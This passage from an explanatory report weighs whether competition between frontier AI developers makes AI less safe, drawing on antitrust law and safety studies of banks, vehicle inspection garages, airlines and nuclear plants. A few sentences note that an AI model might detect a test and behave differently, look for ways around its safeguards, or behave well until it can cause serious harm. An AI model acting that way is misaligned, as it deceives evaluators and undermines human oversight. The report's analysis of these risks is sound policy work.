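A fixed wait would have little effect at first but a much larger one if AI began to build its successors quickly. The table shows the total time between model generations, assuming for simplicity that work on the next generation can't begin until the wait is over.

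| Time needed to build the next model | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 180 days | 194 days | 270 days |
| 30 days | 30 days | 44 days | 120 days |

A 90-day wait makes the cycle 50% longer if a new generation takes 180 days to build, and four times as long if it takes 30. The wait would limit developers to about four generations a year, however fast the AI worked. In practice, the slowdown would be smaller because developers could continue research with older models during the wait.

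Amodei doesn't want development to stop, partly because he thinks democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He estimates that the American lead over China is no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. If American developers produced two generations of models a year and delayed each by 60 to 90 days, they would lose four to six months a year. The lead would then last one to three years if Chinese developers kept their present pace.

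OpenAI proposed a different limit, under which developers would agree on how far AI may surpass human abilities and show that they have sufficient safeguards before going further. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for shared measures of progress that could support such thresholds.

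One suggested measure is perplexity, or how well a model predicts the next piece of text. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that the model gave to the pieces that actually came next, then:

perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

A model that gave two successive words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time. A lower perplexity is better. Developers could compare results on the same text, but perplexity doesn't capture all the skills a model gains from later training, and a developer could cheat by training on the test text. OpenAI therefore wants to combine perplexity with other tests.

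Both companies are asking for common rules, and neither is asking for fewer developers. This fits the view that the number of developers is not the main limit on safety, but it is weak evidence, because no company is likely to recommend its own closure and both would benefit if costly rules kept newcomers out. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that large developers could use such rules to "close the club behind them", and that Amodei says nothing about how to restrain the officials in charge. If he is right about the first point, common rules would also reduce the number of developers over time. Lawmakers could limit that effect by applying the rules only to companies that reach the frontier.

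### Competition law

American law makes it risky for AI developers to agree to slow down. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise between competitors to delay their products looks much like an agreement to restrict output. A concern for safety may not be enough to justify it. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected a professional body's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because low bids would lead to unsafe work.

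A company that slows down by itself, as Anthropic did in November, faces much less legal risk because it has made no agreement with its rivals. A public offer to slow down if everyone else does is harder to classify, since competitors could accept it without meeting. Agreements on safety tests are probably easier to defend than agreements on pace, because each company can still develop as fast as it likes once it passes. Competition authorities also tend to be more suspicious when an industry has few companies, which is also when developers could most easily keep an agreement.

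The president's support wouldn't necessarily protect the companies from antitrust liability. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies argued that government officials had known about and approved their scheme to raise prices, but the Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity. The White House Accord probably avoids the problem because it lets each developer choose its own speed.

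Companies are, however, allowed to jointly ask the government for a law that restricts them all. Developers that want to slow down therefore have a good reason to go to Congress, even if they don't want to keep out newcomers. Congress could exempt agreements on pace from competition law, or set the pace itself, in which case developers wouldn't need an agreement.

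## Evidence from banks, vehicle inspection, airlines and nuclear plants

Frontier AI offers too few cases to measure how competition affects safety, but other industries have had enough firms and failures for economists to study. The results differ by industry. Competition seems to have made vehicle inspectors more lenient, but American nuclear plants apparently became no more dangerous after they entered competitive markets. The main vehicle inspection study measures competition by the number of nearby rivals. Most of the other evidence concerns profits, ownership or price controls, which often change with the number of competitors but can also change without it.

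### What a bank has to lose

A bank's charter value is the future profit its owners would lose if it failed. Keeley (1990) argued in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* that growing competition had reduced this value, and that American banks responded by making riskier investments and holding less capital. Deposit insurance further encouraged this, because banks paid the same rate however much risk they took.

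Suppose a gamble has an even chance of earning a bank's owners $10 million or bankrupting the bank. Bankruptcy would cost them $4 million of their own capital plus the charter value, and the insurer would cover the depositors. If the charter value is $10 million, the owners would lose $2 million on average by gambling, so they refuse. If competition cuts the charter value to $2 million, they would gain $2 million on average, so they accept.

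In a 1988 version of the research, Keeley tested this idea using data on 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986. Falling charter values were associated with rising risk. But interest rates and banking rules also changed a great deal in those years, so competition may not explain all of the increase in risk.

*The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (Boyd and de Nicoló, 2005) reviewed the studies that followed and called the evidence "mixed". It also showed that concentration can make banks riskier, because a bank with few competitors charges higher interest on loans, and borrowers who owe more have a reason to take bigger risks.

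For example, a business borrows $100 and can choose between two projects. The safe one has a 95 percent chance of returning $130, while the risky one has an 85 percent chance of returning $132. Either project returns nothing if it fails. At 10 percent interest, the borrower's expected profit is $19.00 from the safe project and $18.70 from the risky one. At 25 percent, those profits fall to $4.75 and $5.95, so the borrower switches to the risky project and the chance of default triples from 5 to 15 percent. The bank still prefers the higher rate, because its expected repayment rises from $104.50 to $106.25.

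*Bank Competition, Risk, and Asset Allocations* (Boyd, De Nicolò and Jalal, 2007) developed the theory further and examined it with data on about 2,500 American banks and 2,600 banks in 134 non-industrialised countries. Even with thousands of banks to study, economists have not agreed on whether competition makes banking more dangerous.

Boyd and de Nicoló's mechanism doesn't carry over easily to AI, because developers don't lend money to their customers. The charter value argument does, because a leading developer that expects large future profits has a lot to lose from a disaster, while a struggling one may have little.

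Competition can also make a firm more cautious but less safe. *Competition and Risk Taking in Banking* presents a model in which lower profit margins bring banks closer to failure, and they may respond by making safer loans. They still fail more often, because thinner margins leave them less able to absorb losses. An AI developer under similar pressure might test more carefully but be unable to afford good security.

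### Garages that compete to pass cars

New York State licenses private garages to test cars for excess pollution. It also fixes the price of a test, so garages can't compete by charging less, but they can compete by being lenient. Drivers want to pass and may take future repairs elsewhere if they fail.

Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million vehicle tests at more than 11,000 facilities between 2007 and 2010. They counted each facility's rivals within 0.2 miles and allowed for differences in the cars' age, model and mileage. Each additional rival raised the pass rate by 0.09 percentage points, or nine more passes in every 10,000 tests, of which about 700 normally fail. Across the state, this comes to at least 39,000 extra passes in four years.

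In vehicle inspection, the first rival had about three times the average effect on pass rates, which kept rising until there were about six rivals. The pattern is similar for AI in Armstrong and colleagues' model and in Gan's, where the first few rivals add most of the danger.

Bennett and colleagues can't prove that competition caused the leniency, because garages choose where to open. But three comparisons make other explanations less likely:

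- Facilities that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, didn't become more lenient when they had more neighbours.
- Extra rivals had no detectable effect on the pass rates of luxury cars, whose owners seldom switch garages.
- Garages in their first year of business responded to rivals much more strongly than established ones.

Competition between garages had less effect on pass rates for cars that faced a stricter test. A mechanic can erase a car's fault codes and test it before its computer has had time to find the fault again. Cars built between 1996 and 2000 can take the test with two of the computer's self-checks unfinished, but newer cars are allowed only one, which makes this trick harder. Each extra rival garage raised the pass rate by about 0.25 percentage points for the older cars and by almost nothing for the newer ones. The stricter rule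 may have removed most of the effect of competition without reducing the number of garages. However, newer cars also have fewer faults, so mechanics had less reason to cheat.

Vehicle inspection garages are more like the outside companies that test AI models than like AI developers. If developers choose and pay their own testers, having more testers could lead to easier tests, because a developer that dislikes one result can hire a different tester next time. A regulator could prevent this by assigning testers to developers.

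Manufacturers can cheat too. Volkswagen fitted its cars with devices that detected when a test was under way and changed how the car behaved. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that compared carmakers' actual emissions with the competition they faced, and found more cheating where competition was fiercer. An AI model that can detect a test may also behave differently during it, even if its developer never intended this.

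### Airline profits and accidents

Airline passengers, unlike drivers having their cars inspected, want the safety rules enforced. When the United States stopped controlling air fares in 1978, critics worried that airlines would save money on precautions passengers couldn't see.

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, compared the accident rates of 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986 with their operating margins (profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue) in the previous year. When an airline's margin was 7.6 percentage points higher, its expected accident rate was 7.4 percent lower, equivalent to a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures.

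In her basic model, this result fell slightly short of the usual standard of statistical significance. The effect was larger and clearer when she compared each airline with its own record, so managers who were good at both profit and safety probably don't fully explain it. The effect also seemed stronger for smaller airlines, where the same rise in profit margin went with 14 to 19 percent fewer accidents, while the largest airlines showed no clear effect.

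Rose also looked at incidents, which are dangerous events that stop short of an accident. Between 1981 and 1986, each extra percentage point of profit was associated with 4 to 8 percent fewer reported incidents at small airlines. At the largest airlines, reports increased with profit. The more profitable ones weren't necessarily less safe, since a careful airline may report more of what goes wrong.

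These results suggest that competition could make flying more dangerous by reducing profits, but accident rates didn't rise after deregulation. According to the Cato Institute's *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate*, Rose extended the trend from 1955 to 1977 and found that the rates from 1978 to 1986 were close to it or slightly below. The Cato Institute is a think tank that favours deregulation, but a review of American air and rail and British nuclear power, described in edie's *New report reveals energy deregulation will not necessarily cause nuclear danger*, also found no widespread safety lapses after deregulation.

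Both of Rose's findings can be true, because thin profits might make one airline more dangerous than another in the same year while better aircraft make all of them safer over time. Deregulation also removed price controls but left the government's safety rules in place. The trend can't rule out that accident rates would have fallen even further without deregulation.

A later study of 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007, as described by Brigham Young University, found that accidents were most likely when an airline was close to its profit target. An accident was 7 percent less likely for every 10 percent that the airline's profit was above or below the target. One possible reason is that airlines are most tempted to skimp on safety when the savings could be enough to reach the target. AI developers that are nearly level with each other face a similar temptation, though the study measured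 distance from a financial target, not from a rival.

### Nuclear plants in competitive markets

After the United States began to deregulate electricity in the late 1990s, utilities with regulated prices sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to independent companies, which had to sell their power at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

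In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, the economist Catherine Hausman (2014) compared safety changes at the reactors that were sold with those at reactors that weren't, to account for nationwide trends. Her measures were unplanned power changes that signal a malfunction, fires, serious enforcement actions and workers' exposure to radiation. None of these got worse, and they may have improved, although unsafe events are so rare that her estimates are imprecise. The sold plants also produced considerably more electricity.

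Hausman suggests that the new owners had a stronger reason to avoid breakdowns than regulated utilities, which could pass more of their costs on to customers. A nuclear plant is cheap to run once built, so its owner loses a lot of profit every day it is shut.

The improvement is in doubt. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019), Lei and Tsai re-examined the data on emergency shutdowns. After correcting what they considered errors in data and method, they found a much smaller effect, which was no longer statistically significant if they left out 2008 and 2009. Their replication offers no sign that safety deteriorated. Hausman responded in a published comment the same year.

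Even the gains in output didn't occur everywhere. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson 2019) examined reactors in 38 countries and found that similar reforms brought large gains in reliability in the United States and Canada, but modest gains or none elsewhere. It also describes an earlier comparison in which French plants were more reliable than American ones. Researchers at the time partly credited France's national monopoly, which used standard designs and could pass lessons from one site to another. Between 2009 and 2018, however, American plants were available 92 percent of the time and French plants 73 percent.

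A single AI project might share lessons just as easily, though the French record suggests that this advantage may not last. Reliability is also an imperfect guide to safety, since a plant that closes for a thorough repair is less reliable that year but may be safer afterwards.

### Four conditions that make a difference

Competition rewards firms for whatever brings in money. Whether that includes safety depends on what customers want, what they can see, who pays for an accident and whether an inspector can close a dangerous firm. The table compares frontier AI with the other four industries.

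| Industry | Do customers want safety? | Can they see it? | Does the firm bear the loss? | Can an inspector shut it down? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | Less so if their deposits are insured | Hardly | Only in part | Yes |
| Vehicle inspection | No, they want to pass | They see only the result | No, the public breathes the pollution | Yes, if it detects the cheating |
| Airlines | Yes | Hardly | To a large extent | Yes |
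| Nuclear plants | Yes, but few can choose their plant | No | Lost output, but not all the harm from a disaster | Yes |
| Frontier AI | They want reliability, but not always refusals | Reliability in part, protection from catastrophe hardly at all | A small part of a catastrophe | Not in the United States at present |

AI customers who want reliability resemble airline passengers, and competition can serve them well, as supporters of a race to the top argue. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack is more like the driver of a polluting car, and will look for a developer willing to provide it.

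Customers may be unable to judge safety even when it matters greatly to them. *Airline Safety*, a statistical study, found that the accident records of American domestic airlines differed less than they would by chance alone. Passengers therefore had no basis for calling any of these airlines especially safe, even though crashes are hard to hide. A company choosing between AI models has even less evidence to judge safety by, because no model has yet caused a catastrophe.

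Owners of nuclear plants bear some of the losses from accidents but not all of them. In 1987 the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on nuclear liability, required plants to maintain about $660 million in cover (Dubin and Rothwell, *Preparing for the Improbable*, 1987). A very serious accident could cost far more, but the law limits what the owner must pay. An AI developer's assets similarly limit what it can pay.

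A regulator can make up for part of this by making developers lose money over faults that would harm other people. Suppose a developer earns $100 million a day and could gain $200 million by skipping a test, but skipping it adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a serious fault. If the harm would fall entirely on strangers, the developer profits by skipping the test. If a regulator would find the fault and shut the company down for 30 days, the company would lose $3 billion. The added 10% chance of that loss has an expected cost of $300 million, which is more than the developer would gain by skipping the test.

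Hausman says her explanation depends on a strong regulator that can close unsafe plants, and she warns that her result might not hold under looser rules. Careful inspection also seems to help by itself. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) found that reactors whose operating licences took longer to review later had fewer reportable safety events. This is a correlation, but it held after many statistical controls.

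The power to close a firm achieves little unless the regulator is good at detecting violations. New York revoked the licences of 66 garages in 2010 and suspended those of 109, yet garages with more rivals still passed more cars. US oversight of frontier AI also lacks the power to close firms, since the White House Accord has no penalties and the regulator that Amodei wants doesn't yet exist. AI differs most from the nuclear plants on this condition, so their record offers little reassurance about AI companies today.

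### Limits of the comparison

Inspectors in these industries know what to look for. A garage, for example, tests for pollutants that doctors have studied for decades. But nobody has a complete list of the ways a very capable AI system could go wrong.

The Atomic Energy Commission faced a similar difficulty when it began writing rules for nuclear power in the 1950s. According to *Book Review*, an online essay about a history of nuclear power, it had no record of accidents to learn from. It therefore imagined the worst accident that could realistically happen to a reactor and asked designers to prove that the reactor would remain safe in that accident. An AI regulator could try the same method, but it would be harder to apply because an AI system, unlike a reactor, might look for ways around its safeguards.

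The older industries also learn from frequent small failures. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* notes that minor nuclear incidents often reveal conditions that could lead to serious accidents. The AI breaches of 2026 may also reveal such conditions, but developers have only just begun to collect these cases. Disasters are too rare to measure even in nuclear power, so Hausman has to assume that plants with fewer small failures are less likely to have one. That assumption is weaker for AI if a more capable system could behave well until it was able to cause serious harm.

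The largest difference between AI and these industries is the prize for being first. A garage that passes a dirty car gains one customer, and a bank that wins a gamble doesn't take over the industry. In Gan's model, most of the pressure on AI developers comes from competing for a far larger prize, and none of these studies measures anything like it. The effect of an extra rival could therefore be much larger in AI than among New York's garages.

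A nuclear plant that closes for a month of repairs loses that month's income but can sell electricity at the market price when it reopens, while an AI developer that pauses for a month may lose its lead.
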